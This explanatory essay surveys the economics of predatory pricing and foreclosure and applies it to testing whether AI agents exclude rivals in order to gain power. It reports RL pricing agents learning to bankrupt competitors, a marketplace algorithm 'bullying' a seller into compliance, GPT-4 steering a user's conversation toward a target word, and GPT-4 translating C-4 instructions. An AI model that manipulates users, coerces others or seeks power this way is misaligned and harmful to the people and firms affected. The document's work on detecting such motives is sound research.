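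Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar conclusions while accepting much of McGee's case. In their model, fighting any one competitor is always less profitable than sharing the market with it, so fighting pays only because it deters later competitors. They also find that as the competitors' doubts shrink towards zero, so does the probability that the incumbent ever has to fight, but deterrence remains. An experimenter who looked only for price wars could therefore miss successful exclusion, which would show up as shops that never opened.

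Trockel was not satisfied with an explanation based on doubts about payoffs and changed the order of moves instead. If the chain decides how to respond before it learns whether the competitor has opened, the competitor must guess what the chain has chosen. Staying out can then be reasonable even if everyone knows all the payoffs. In all of these models, competitors must know about earlier fights, so a long record of aggression would do little to deter a simulated firm that observes only last month's prices.

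### Rivals that can run out of money

A richer firm may be able to outlast a poorer one in a price war. Economists call this the long-purse or deep-pocket theory and usually trace it to Lester Telser's work in 1966. But Telser also pointed out that a rival that could make money after the price war should be able to raise enough money to survive it. Knowing this, the richer firm wouldn't start the war.

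*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why lenders might not provide the money. An investor who can't fully monitor a manager may threaten to stop funding the firm if its results are poor, to give the manager more reason to produce good ones. But the threat also gives competitors a reason to make the firm's results poor.

Suppose the baker across the road will lose her loan if she misses a profit target. A price war costs the incumbent 6,000 and raises the chance that she misses the target from 20 to 60 per cent. If her closure is worth 1,500 a month to the incumbent, the expected gain is 0.4 × 1,500 = 600 a month, which covers the cost of the war in ten months. If the bank renewed half of all loans after a missed target, covering the cost would take twenty months. Lenient lending therefore makes predation less attractive,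 but it also makes it easier for the baker to take money out of the business and blame a bad year. Bolton and Scharfstein's optimal contract balances these two problems, so it may leave some incentive to prey.

By about 2000, economists had largely moved away from McGee's view. Patrick Bolton, Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan wrote in *Predatory Pricing* that economists now agreed predation could be a fully rational strategy. They knew of no major economic article from the previous 30 years that had claimed otherwise. Bolton was not a neutral observer, since he had helped build some of the models behind this view. The models establish that predation can be profitable under certain conditions, but not how often real markets meet those conditions.

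### Why a monopolist might not foreclose its rivals

A different puzzle is why a monopoly supplier would foreclose the firms it sells to. Suppose the only flour mill in a region sells to many competing bakers. The flour for a loaf costs the mill 1 to produce, the baker's other costs are 2, and a single owner of both the mill and the bakeries would maximize profit by selling loaves for 7. Competition among the bakers keeps the price of a loaf at the price of the flour plus 2. The mill can therefore charge 5 for the flour, so that loaves sell for 7, and collect the whole margin of 4. It would gain nothing by driving the bakers out and selling the bread itself.

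According to the single-monopoly-profit argument, a monopolist can collect its profit only once. McGee used this argument to explain why Standard Oil, which had a monopoly in refining, did not need another in drilling or retailing. It would want other firms to distribute its products as cheaply as possible, because that would leave more profit for the refinery.

The argument fails if a monopolist can take money from someone outside the deal. In a 1987 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, a buyer values a machine at 100 and the incumbent can make one for 50. A newcomer, whose cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, may appear later. Without a contract, the newcomer enters whenever its cost is below 50 and charges 50. The buyer and the incumbent each expect to gain 25.

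Now suppose they sign a contract in advance, with a price of 75 and a penalty of 50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer still gains 25, because a newcomer must charge 25 or less to make switching worthwhile. The incumbent earns 25 with probability 3/4 and collects the penalty of 50 with probability 1/4, for an expected profit of 31.25. The extra money comes from efficient newcomers, which have to charge less. The contract also shuts out any newcomer with a cost between 25 and 50, even though its cost is lower than the incumbent's.

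Michael Whinston's 1990 model concerns a monopolist that also faces competition in a second market. In a simple example, the only producer of sourdough in town makes a profit of 5 on each loaf and competes with another shop for cakes. If it commits to selling sourdough and cakes only as a package, every customer it loses to the other shop also costs it the 5 on sourdough. It therefore competes harder for cake customers, and the other shop may no longer be able to cover its rent. If the other shop survives, the package can leave the monopolist worse off than selling the products separately would. The argument for tying is much weaker if customers always use the two products together in fixed proportions, because cheap cakes then increase demand for the monopolist's sourdough.

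A firm can also hurt a competitor by raising the competitor's supply costs. In a 1990 model by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop, two suppliers, such as flour mills, serve two competing retailers, such as bakeries. If one mill buys a bakery and refuses to sell to the other bakery, the second mill becomes that bakery's only supplier and can charge it more. The bakery then has to raise its prices, which helps its competitor. But the result depends on whether the merged firm can commit to refusing, because it might be tempted to resume selling flour at just below the second mill's price, which would undo the scheme.

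Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole's survey, *A Primer on Foreclosure*, emphasizes a further problem, that a monopolist may be unable to collect its profit even once. Suppose a mill supplies two bakeries, the price of a loaf is 12 minus the total number of loaves sold, and there are no other costs. The most profitable total is 6 loaves, which sell for 6 each and bring in 36. The mill could charge each bakery 18 for enough flour to make 3 loaves.

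After the first bakery has signed, however, the mill can secretly sell the second one enough flour for 4.5 loaves. The price of bread then falls to 4.5, and the second bakery will pay up to 20.25 for its flour. The first bakery, which paid 18, takes in only 13.5. If it expects this, it won't agree to pay 18. In equilibrium, each bakery buys enough for 4 loaves and pays 16, so the mill gets 32. By supplying only one bakery, the mill could get the full 36. Foreclosure is therefore worth 4 to the mill because it lets the mill exploit the monopoly it already has, without creating a second one.

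### The designer decides whether power pays

Whoever writes a simulation makes the choices that settle these questions in theory. *Algorithmic Predation*, by Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), uses two versions of a market based on Selten's 1965 model, in which customers gradually move to cheaper firms. In one, a firm leaves permanently if its demand falls too low, and the survivors take over its customers. In the other, firms stay however badly they do.

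The version with exits removes several of McGee's objections. Nobody can reopen a failed firm, no newcomers arrive, and firms can't buy each other. Firms can't charge less than cost, so a predator gives up some profit but never makes an operating loss. These simplifications are reasonable for studying predation, but they make exclusion more attractive than it would be in a market with easy entry. A designer could make exclusion less attractive by replacing every bankrupt firm the next day or by giving every firm unlimited credit.

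Agents that exclude rivals when exclusion pays might also exclude them when it doesn't, so an experiment is much more informative if it tests them in matched markets of both kinds. In the commitment example, an experimenter could set the cost of preparing at 2, 5 and 7 in otherwise identical markets. An agent that wants power only for the profit it brings should prepare when the cost is 5, but not when it is 2 or 7.

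With the two bakeries, the experimenter could keep costs and customers the same and change only whether a new baker takes over the empty premises within weeks. If the agent starts a price war only when the premises will stay empty, its behavior depends on whether the monopoly will last. If it starts the same war in both markets, the prospect of a lasting monopoly probably isn't the reason.

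## How to tell whether an agent excludes rivals for the power it brings

A bakery that can make a loaf for 2 can charge 3.90 and eventually drive out a competitor across the road whose loaves cost 4 to make. It gives nothing up by doing so, because the competitor would have undercut any price above 4. To tell whether the bakery cut its price to get rid of the competitor, we need to know what it would have charged if its price had no effect on whether the competitor survived.

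### Sacrifice and recoupment

In *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981), Ordover and Willig propose a legal standard that classes an action as predatory if it would be unprofitable without the rival's exit but is profitable with it. To apply the standard, they compare the action with an alternative that is less dangerous to the rival, and work out what each would earn if the rival remained able to compete in either case. If the alternative would earn more, the firm has sacrificed profit for the extra monopoly power that the rival's exit would bring.

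Suppose a bakery with a rival chooses between a high price and a low one. The high price earns 5 this year and 10 next year, and the rival stays open. The low price loses 10 this year but forces the rival to close, and the bakery then earns 30 next year. In a second market, everything is the same except that the low price earns 8 this year instead of losing 10.

| | Low price, rival closes | Low price, rival stays anyway | High price, rival stays |
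|---|---|---|---|
| First market | −10 + 30 = 20 | −10 + 10 = 0 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Second market | 8 + 30 = 38 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

In both markets the low price is the most profitable choice, and the rival closes. In the first market, the low price earns the baker 20 and the high price earns 15. If the rival stayed open regardless, the low price would earn 0 and the baker would charge the high price, so the low price is predatory. In the second market, the low price would earn 18 even if the rival stayed open, which is still more than 15. The baker may welcome the rival's closure, but it is a side effect of a price he would have charged anyway.

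Ordover and Willig add that the alternative must be profitable when the rival competes against it. A firm that refuses to go along with a cartel may earn less than it could have, but that doesn't make it a predator. Similarly, in simulations where agents can collude, an agent that undercuts a collusive price gives up profit but isn't necessarily trying to bankrupt anyone.

They also show why selling below cost is often evidence of predation. If a bakery sells bread at 5 and its last ten loaves cost 6 each to bake, baking ten fewer would save 60 and lose at most 50 in revenue. So if the rival were certain to survive, the bakery would do better to bake less. But this reasoning assumes that today's sales affect future profits only through their effect on the rival. A bakery that gives away free samples also sells below cost, and it may be doing so to attract regular customers.

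The sacrifice also does not have to come first. In one of Ordover and Willig's examples, a firm responds to a new rival by replacing an expensive research programme that would have improved its products with a cheaper one that redesigns them to exclude the rival. The firm's short-run profit may rise. The redesign is still predatory if the better products would have earned the firm more with the rival in business. An experimenter who searched a log for months of losses would miss this kind of predation.

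The definition covers only rivals already in the market, but a similar comparison works for some kinds of entry deterrence. The oven in the earlier example was useful only for fighting a newcomer. If the newcomer's decision to enter or stay out were already fixed, buying the oven would reduce the incumbent's profit, so the only reason to buy it is to change that decision.

### When the rival might close anyway

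In *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, Cabral and Riordan (1997) objected to assuming that the rival would survive, since firms also close for reasons other than predation. Under their rival-viability test, an action is predatory if a different action would make the rival more likely to survive and would be more profitable if the rival's chance of survival were unaffected. They therefore hold the chance of exit at its actual level instead of setting it to zero.

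The two versions can disagree when a firm learns from experience. Suppose a baker would earn 0 this year at a low price and 5 at a high price, but would bake more at the low price and so learn to make bread more cheaply. Next year an experienced baker would earn 14 with a rival or 40 without one, and an inexperienced baker would earn 10 or 30. The rival has a 50 per cent chance of closing if the price is low and 30 per cent if it is high.

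If the rival were certain to survive, the low price would earn 14 and the high price 15, so the low price is predatory by Ordover and Willig's standard. If the chance of closure is held at 50 per cent for both prices, the low price earns an average of 27 and the high price 5 + 20 = 25, so the low price isn't predatory by Cabral and Riordan's standard. The results differ because the experience gained by charging the low price is worth more to a monopolist, and the baker had a fair chance of becoming one whatever he charged.

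Their model also gives experimenters a reason to report how large any predation is, as well as whether it occurs. If a firm can adjust its output in small steps, and each increase makes the rival slightly more likely to leave, the most profitable output is always at least a little higher than it would be if the chance of exit were fixed. A bakery that charges 5.98 when it would otherwise have charged 6 then technically counts as predatory.

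### Building an advantage or denying one

*The Economics of Predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2014) also examines the tension between learning and predation. In the model, two firms compete for one customer at a time, and each sale lowers the winner's cost of producing later units. In the main example, a firm's first unit costs 10, its second 7.5, and the cost eventually falls to 3.25. A firm can leave the market, and a new one may take its place.

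A firm's best price satisfies

MR − c + B + ϒD = 0

where MR is marginal revenue (the extra revenue from selling slightly more) and c is the current cost of a unit. B is the advantage-building motive: how much the firm's expected future profits rise if it makes the sale and becomes more efficient. D is the advantage-denying motive: how much those profits would fall if the rival made a sale and became more efficient instead. ϒ is the probability that the rival makes the sale if the firm doesn't. If B and D were zero, the firm would follow the textbook rule of setting marginal revenue equal to cost. The larger they are, the lower its price.

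Besanko and colleagues found three equilibria for the same costs and demand. In the least aggressive one, both firms start by charging 5.05, both survive, and the price settles at 5.24. In the most aggressive one, each firm offers to pay the first customer 34.78 to take its product. The firm that wins this customer then charges between 0.08 and 1.24, and its rival has a 22 per cent chance of leaving in each round until it makes a sale. Once the rival leaves, the remaining firm raises its price to about 8.6.

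Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the firms expect. If they think a price war will work, they set prices low enough to make it work. This makes any market experiment harder to interpret, because agents that never exclude a rival may be pursuing profit just as competently as agents that do.

The same economists split the two motives into smaller parts in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2019). Just after the first sale in the aggressive equilibrium, the leader's B is about 4 and its D about 39. When the leader has nothing left to learn, B is 0 and D about 42, yet it still charges 1.24 for a unit that costs 3.25, which efficiency can't explain. In the peaceful equilibrium, an equally experienced leader facing the same beginner charges 5.59.

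The opening battle for the first customer is harder to interpret, because a firm can seek power by improving itself, and this decomposition counts that as building an advantage. In that battle, B is about 46 and D only about 1. In the peaceful equilibrium, the same sale brings the same cost saving, but B is only about 6. Most of the difference is presumably the value of the monopoly that the first sale is likely to lead to.

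Besanko and colleagues also calculated the outcome if firms had to ignore some of these motives when setting prices. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. When firms ignored only how their prices affected the rival's exit in the current round, an equilibrium close to monopoly remained, with an index of 0.95 instead of 0.96. When they ignored the advantage-denying motive entirely, only a peaceful equilibrium remained, with an index of 0.50.

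The narrow restriction does so little because it only cuts the link between price and immediate exit. A firm that takes a sale from its rival today still keeps the rival weak, and so more likely to leave later. But a definition that treats every attempt to deny a rival an advantage as predatory is too broad. Under it, even the less experienced firm counts as predatory in the peaceful equilibrium, although neither firm is about to leave.

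### The same test in alignment research

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have developed formal definitions of instrumental goals that work in much the same way. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. Arrows in these diagrams run from an agent's decision to the things it affects, and on to its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. In the bakery's diagram, one path runs from price through this year's sales to profit, and another runs from price through the rival's exit to next year's profit.

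An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. To check for one, Everitt and colleagues keep the agent's best action but give the variable the value it would have had under a different action. In the first market in the table, this means the bakery keeps its low price while the rival behaves as if the price were high. The bakery then earns 0 instead of 20. In the second market, it earns 18 instead of 38. The rival's exit contributes to profit in both markets, so the bakery has an instrumental control incentive on it in both.

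Ordover and Willig's method gives the same 0 and 18, but they compare them with the 15 that the high price would earn. This comparison shows whether the exit changed the agent's choice, whereas an instrumental control incentive shows only that the exit is useful and that the agent can influence it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through the variable to utility. An agent therefore has no such incentive to bankrupt competitors in a market where firms can't fail. Where there is a path, the diagram alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal structure.

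The diagrams also suggest how to remove an incentive. A system that recommends posts may learn to change users' opinions to get more clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Similarly, a designer could reward a pricing agent for the profit it would have made if its rival had stayed in business, which would turn Ordover and Willig's standard into a training objective.

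Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if some other action would be just as good for it were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

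In the bakery example, this means assuming that the rival closes whatever price the baker sets. In the first market, the high price would then earn 5 + 30 = 35, more than the 20 from the low price. The baker would have no reason to cut his price, so he intended the exit. In the second market, the high price would still earn only 35, less than the 38 from the low price, so the exit is not a sufficient reason for the low price.

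So far this agrees with the economists, but Ward and colleagues also allow an action to have several reasons. Alice might donate to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, when no one of these reasons would have been enough. In the second market, the low price beats the high price by 23, of which 3 comes from this year's sales and 20 from the exit. If the high price also brought just one of these gains, it would still be worse than the low price, but if it brought both, the two prices would be equal. So if the diagram includes this year's sales as a separate variable, the full definition implies that the baker intends both the exit and the sales.

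Ordover and Willig's stricter standard is more useful for a test of power-seeking because it covers only the cases in which an agent gives something up to gain power. Ward and colleagues' full definition would count many rivals' exits as intended just because they were profitable, including some caused by an efficient firm that would have charged the same price anyway.

Despite this difference, the economists' tests and Ward and colleagues' definition rely on the same experiment, which is to break the link between the agent's action and the power it would gain, and check whether another action becomes at least as good. Ordover and Willig hold the rival's survival fixed, Cabral and Riordan hold its chance of exit fixed, and Ward and colleagues hold its exit fixed. This is much easier in a simulation than in court, because the experimenter can rerun the market with the link broken. The two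 versions of the market in *Algorithmic Predation*, one with exits and one without, allow this kind of comparison.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

All of this assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes checking this by measuring how much better we can predict an agent's choices if we assume it tends to act to serve a particular goal than if we guess at random.

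Suppose an agent in the first market charges the low price 90 per cent of the time. A random guess gives each price a probability of 1/2. A model based on profit can give the low price a probability of 0.9, because that price earns 20 instead of 15. The model's average improvement over the random guess is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

This score doesn't show that profit is the agent's final goal, since the goal "close the other bakery" would predict its choices equally well. The matched markets described earlier can distinguish these goals, because only an agent that wants profit should stop fighting when a new baker will take over the empty premises. Even a perfect score shows only that a goal describes the agent's behavior well, and the agent may have no internal representation of that goal.

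### Where the tests can mislead

Ward and colleagues designed a behavioural version of their definition for cases where nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs or goals. An experimenter fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as the definition based on beliefs and utility if the agent makes the best possible choice every time an outcome is fixed, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. Real agents may not meet these conditions.

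An agent can also pass the behavioural test without representing its rival. For example, a trial-and-error learner might observe only its own last price and profit. If it is trained in a market where rivals can fail, it may learn to keep its price low because higher profits eventually follow, and it may learn to charge more if it is retrained where they can't fail. Its policy changes when the experimenter stops low prices from driving rivals out, so rivals' exits help explain why training produced the low price. But because the agent has no concept of a rival, there is no reason to expect it to look for competitors to remove in a different kind of market.

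Without retraining, the opposite error is possible. An agent that learned to fight price wars where rivals could fail may keep fighting in a market where they can't, either because it can't tell the difference or because its policy no longer changes. Under the behavioural definition, it would appear not to intend the exit, even though exits made price wars profitable in training. An experiment on motive should therefore break the link both with and without retraining, since testing the finished agent shows how it generalizes and retraining shows what the market rewards.

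Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition of intention to two kinds of AI system. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level didn't change its route when they placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it intended to get the coin.

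They also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit when the user said "apple", but stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model steered the conversation first towards monkeys, then towards bananas. Its written reasoning described "monkey" as a step towards its goal, which makes this a clear example of an instrumental goal.

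The stated reason matches the behavior in that example, but it doesn't always. A language model that runs a shop may write that it is cutting prices "to crush the competition" because such phrases are common in business writing, and it might have set the same price without writing that. It may also describe a predatory price as a way to gain market share. A better test is to change the fact that the reason depends on. If the model writes that it is cutting prices to drive out a rival, the experimenter can tell it that the rival has unlimited funding and see whether it still cuts them.

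Changing a prompt can have unintended effects. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. It refused when the prompt added that the user already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but a naive reading of the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, a sentence about a rival's unlimited funding might bring antitrust law into a model's reasoning. One check is to give the model the same information about a firm in another town, which should not affect the model's prices.

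## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to drive rivals out

In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler trained software firms to maximize profit in a market where a firm that loses too many customers has to close. A firm with much lower costs than its two competitors learned to price one or both of them out of the market without being programmed to. Learning agents can therefore discover how to exclude rivals, but it is harder to tell whether they do it for the power it brings, because this market's rules largely determine what a rival's exit is worth.

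### A market where customers move slowly

Reinhard Selten published the underlying model in 1965, thirteen years before the chain-store paradox. Several firms sell the same product for a fixed number of rounds. Each has a unit cost c and a demand D, which is the price at which it would sell nothing. A firm that charges p sells D − p units and earns

(p − c)(D − p)

Customers then drift towards the cheaper firms, and the firm's demand becomes

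D + (average price − p)

A firm that charges 0.1 less than the average starts the next round with 0.1 more demand. Only some customers switch to a cheaper firm, perhaps because the others are loyal or find switching a nuisance. A low price is an investment, since the firm earns less now but has more demand in every later round. This investment stops paying off as the last round approaches, so prices tend to start low and rise even if no firm can fail.

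Pieroth and colleagues added an exit rule, inspired by a model that Stanisław Bylka and others published in 2000. A firm leaves permanently when its demand falls below its unit cost, because it can no longer sell anything at a profit. The survivors share its customers in proportion to their own demand. The number of customers corresponds to the area under the demand line, which grows with the square of demand, so the rule adds the squares of the firms' demands. If two firms leave with demands of 0.7 each and the only survivor has a demand of 1.6, the survivor's demand rises to √(1.6² + 0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.88.

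### Training the firms and checking the result

Three firms competed for four rounds, each starting with a demand of 1. Two had a unit cost of 0.8. The third firm's unit cost varied over 60 evenly spaced values from 0.42 to 0.95, from far below its rivals' cost to clearly above it. Profits in every round counted equally, so the agents had reason to give up early profits for larger later ones.

Each firm had its own neural network, which turned what the firm could observe into a probability distribution over prices. The networks learned by self-play, competing against one another in the market repeatedly. The training algorithm adjusted each network so that it became more likely to choose prices that had led to higher total profits. The researchers used two algorithms. Reinforce applies this idea directly. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limits how much a single update can change the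 policy and trains a second network to estimate future profit.

A training run consisted of 1,000 updates, each based on 20,000 simulated markets, so the firms in one run played 20 million markets. In one of the two information settings, every firm saw all firms' demand, and in the other, each firm knew only the round number. Five runs for each combination of cost, algorithm and information setting made 1,200 runs in all.

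Learning algorithms that play against each other don't always settle into an equilibrium, so the researchers checked whether these had. They held two firms' learned strategies fixed, divided the third firm's possible prices and observations into a grid, and searched for its most profitable reply. The firm's error is how much more profit that reply earns than its learned strategy, and it was never more than 0.032. The search grows exponentially with the number of rounds, which limited the analysis to four rounds.

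An error of 0.032 is small for an efficient firm. When the third firm's cost was below 0.685, its error was at most 5 per cent of the best profit it could have made. The rivals' errors in the same range were at most 0.010, which is also the most that a firm with a cost of 0.8 can earn in the first round. In the worst case, a rival was missing about half of the profit available to it. The researchers attribute this large share to dividing by a number close to zero, which is reasonable if the question is how much money the rival lost, but a rival that misses half of its small profit could also be missing a way to survive.

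The method comes from *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023), which proves that the estimated error is an upper bound on the true error, but only in the limit of ever finer grids and ever more simulations. The proof also assumes that small changes in price cause small changes in profit. The exit rule breaks this assumption, because a tiny price cut can decide whether a rival stays. In one of the paper's examples, one player rewards the other only for choosing exactly √2, which the grid never contains, so the search never finds the best reply. In the paper's experiments, however, the check was reliable even in games that didn't fully meet its assumptions.

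The check also accepts any equilibrium, including one that rests on threats a firm wouldn't carry out, as in the chain-store game. This probably matters little here, at least when firms see only the round number, because they can't threaten to respond to a rival's behavior if they never observe it.

### Four regimes

The third firm's cost determined which of four outcomes occurred. When its cost was lowest, it drove out both rivals, which the researchers call dominance. With a smaller cost advantage, it drove out one rival and shared the market with the other (predation). When costs were closer, all three firms survived (competition). When its cost was high enough, the other two drove it out (marginalization).

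At a cost of 0.51, for example, PPO learned a strategy in which the efficient firm initially charged close to its cost. One rival had left the market by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. Both algorithms found the same four regimes, and letting firms see one another's demand made no significant difference.

Pieroth and colleagues compared economic welfare in these markets with welfare at equilibrium in a market without exits. Welfare is the sum of the firms' profits and consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. Consumers did noticeably better where predation, dominance or marginalization was only just possible, because the firms had to cut prices sharply to force anyone out. As the third firm's cost fell further within the dominance regime, exclusion became easier, the monopoly began earlier, and the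 consumers' gain shrank. Total welfare followed much the same pattern, and was sometimes higher with exits than without.

These welfare gains depend partly on the length of the game. If a rival leaves after the third round of four, customers get three rounds of low prices and one round of monopoly. If the market lasted another twenty rounds, the losses from monopoly could easily outweigh the gains from low prices.

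### A price war worked by hand

This example of the exit rule uses illustrative prices, not the ones the agents learned. The efficient firm has a cost of 0.51 and charges 0.55 for three rounds, while both rivals charge 0.85. The average price is 0.75, so each rival loses 0.1 of demand per round and the efficient firm gains 0.2.

| Round | Efficient firm's demand | Efficient firm's profit | Each rival's demand | Each rival's profit |
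|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.026 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.034 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.470 | closed | – |

In the third round the rivals' demand is below their price, so they sell nothing. Their demand then falls to 0.7, below their cost of 0.8, and they close. The efficient firm gains their customers, raises its price to about 1.20 (ignoring the model's price ceiling) and earns more than six times as much in the last round as in the first three together.

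In the first round the agent earned 0.018, whereas a price of 0.755 would have brought in about 0.060. Low prices in this market attract future customers, so the best price for a single round is the wrong comparison for judging whether the agent made the sacrifice that Ordover and Willig's definition requires.

*Algorithmic Predation* gives equations for the equilibrium of the same market without exits, when firms can't observe demand. With costs of 0.51, 0.8 and 0.8 and no selling below cost, the efficient firm charges 0.51 in the first round, then about 0.64, 0.80 and 0.95. It makes no profit in the first round even though no rival can fail, so starting at or near cost isn't evidence of predation in this market. In the worked example, the firm sacrifices profit in rounds two and three, when it keeps its price at 0.55 instead of raising it.

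### Is the efficient firm seeking power?

The possibility of exit changed the firms' prices. In the no-exit equilibrium just described, the rivals' demand falls to about 0.81 and stays there, just above the level at which they would have had to close. With the exit rule, the learned prices at the same cost differed substantially from the equilibrium prices, and one rival left. Comparing the two cases comes close to breaking the link between an agent's actions and its rivals' survival, as the earlier tests of motive require. But the exit rule changes all three firms' incentives at once, so the comparison can't isolate the efficient firm's reasons.

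The rule also creates most of the reward. In this model, a firm's profit in any round depends only on its own cost, price and demand, so rivals affect it only through the movement of customers. If the closed firms' customers in the worked example had stopped buying the product, the efficient firm would have entered the last round with a demand of 1.6 instead of 1.88 and earned 0.297 instead of 0.470. Its total profit would have been 0.375, less than the 0.438 it earns in the no-exit equilibrium. The price war is profitable only because the survivor automatically receives the closed firms' customers and keeps them, since no new firm can open.

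The agents stopped excluding rivals when their costs were similar, but this is weak evidence that exclusion was only a means to profit, because the agents couldn't sell below cost. If both rivals charge 0.80, the efficient firm can reduce each one's demand by at most a third of the difference between 0.80 and its own cost in each round. With a cost of 0.6 or more, it can't push their demand below 0.8 in three rounds, and an exit after the fourth is worthless. So over part of the range in which the third firm had the lowest cost, if its rivals were determined to stay, it couldn't exclude them early enough for anyone to benefit.

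At the other end of the range, a firm may fail without any rival trying to remove it. A firm with a cost of 0.95 starts with a demand of only 1. Suppose it charges 0.95 and the other two charge 0.90, the best single-round price at their cost. Its demand then falls to about 0.97 after one round and 0.93 after two, and it has to close. Its competitors gain, but they would have charged the same price in a market that lasted only one round.

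When demand is unobserved, a trained firm's entire strategy is four prices, one for each round, so the firm can't detect that a rival is struggling or has left the market. Training over twenty million practice markets selected a price schedule that tends to be profitable against the rivals' schedules. This schedule exploits rivals' exit but contains no information about it. The fully informed firms behaved in much the same way, so they may not have needed that information either. As with the earlier example of a learner that has no concept of a rival, this behavior is a poor guide to what the agents would do in other markets.

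### Measuring the predatory incentive

The researchers based a measure of predation on Ordover and Willig's definition. For each round, they compared a firm's profit with its profit in the no-exit equilibrium:

predatory incentive = recoupment − sacrifice

Sacrifice is the sum of a firm's shortfalls against the benchmark before the first rival leaves, and recoupment is the sum of its gains over the benchmark from then on. Rounds in which the firm beats the benchmark before the exit, or falls short of it afterward, count as zero. If no rival leaves, the whole measure is zero.

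In the worked example, the efficient firm's profits over the four rounds would be 0, 0.078, 0.169 and 0.191 if no firm exited. It sacrifices 0.052 in the second round and 0.135 in the third, a total of 0.187. It recoups 0.279 in the fourth round, so its predatory incentive is 0.279 − 0.187 = 0.092. This excludes the 0.018 it gained in the first round.

A firm can have a positive score without sacrificing anything, however. If it charges exactly the no-exit prices and a rival closes because of a third firm's actions, it gives up nothing but still scores above zero because it inherits some customers. Something similar happened in the experiment's predation regime, where the efficient firm drove out one of two identical high-cost rivals. The measure was also positive for the high-cost firms, because one of them survived and gained market share.

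Scoring every market without an exit as zero causes the opposite problem, because a firm that gives up most of its profit in a failed attempt to bankrupt a rival gets the same score as a firm that never tried. The measure also compares two whole markets, and every firm's prices may differ between them, whereas Ordover and Willig compare two actions open to the same firm. A fairer test would apply their standard directly and hold the rivals' strategies fixed.

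### Undercutting in a simulated economy

Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, 2024) put learning firms into a model of an entire economy, with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 firms selling consumer goods. The consumer-goods firms normally follow simple rules, such as moving their price towards the market average. The researchers replaced between one and 20 of them with Q-learning agents, which keep a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and usually choose the action with the highest value.

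A lone learner's strategy depended on how many firms each customer compared before buying. When customers compared only two or three, the learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, since some customers would find nothing cheaper. The researchers call this strategy "market power". When customers compared more firms, the learner charged slightly less than its competitors and sold much more, which the researchers call "dumping". When three or more learners shared one table and customers compared five firms, the learners produced moderate amounts and sold them at about the market price. The researchers call this "perfect competition", though they acknowledge that this stretches the term.

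When four learners each had their own table, some dumped and others charged the market price. With 15 learners, a third group charged very high prices. Learners with separate tables earned more on average than those that had to share one.

The rule-based firms sometimes went bankrupt while a learner was undercutting them. Brusatin and colleagues describe the dumping strategy as lowering prices "to eliminate competition", but they didn't test for that motive. A simpler explanation is that customers buy first from the cheapest firm they visit, so undercutting the others brings in sales immediately, whether or not anybody fails. Bankrupt firms also recovered after a while, so no lasting monopoly could make up for profits sacrificed to drive them out. The learner saw only how its price compared with the average and whether it had produced too much or too little, so it couldn't tell whether a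 particular competitor was close to bankruptcy.

The learners' own survival isn't good evidence of an instrumental goal either. They learned to avoid bankruptcy, but the designers had made survival part of the goal by including a penalty of 100 for going bankrupt in the reward, in addition to any lost profit.

These firms show that the same goal can lead to very different means. The lone learner with the most freedom to set its price had that freedom because its customers didn't shop around, and it didn't need to remove any rivals. When high prices were no longer profitable, it lowered them to sell more. With enough capable learners in the market, neither strategy worked if every firm adopted it.

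### Platforms and power stations

The owner of an online marketplace can exclude a seller by not showing the seller's products to customers, without changing its own prices. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) simulates a platform whose Q-learning algorithm chooses which products to display, while the sellers use similar algorithms to set prices. In one version, the platform also sells its own products and maximizes the combined profit from fees and sales.

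This platform learned what Courthoud calls a "bullying" strategy. It hid the independent seller whenever the seller departed from the pricing strategy that suited the platform. The seller learned to comply, prices were high, and most of the profit went to the platform's own sales division. After training, the platform no longer had to hide the seller, and an outsider would have noticed only that the platform's own products were cheaper than the seller's.

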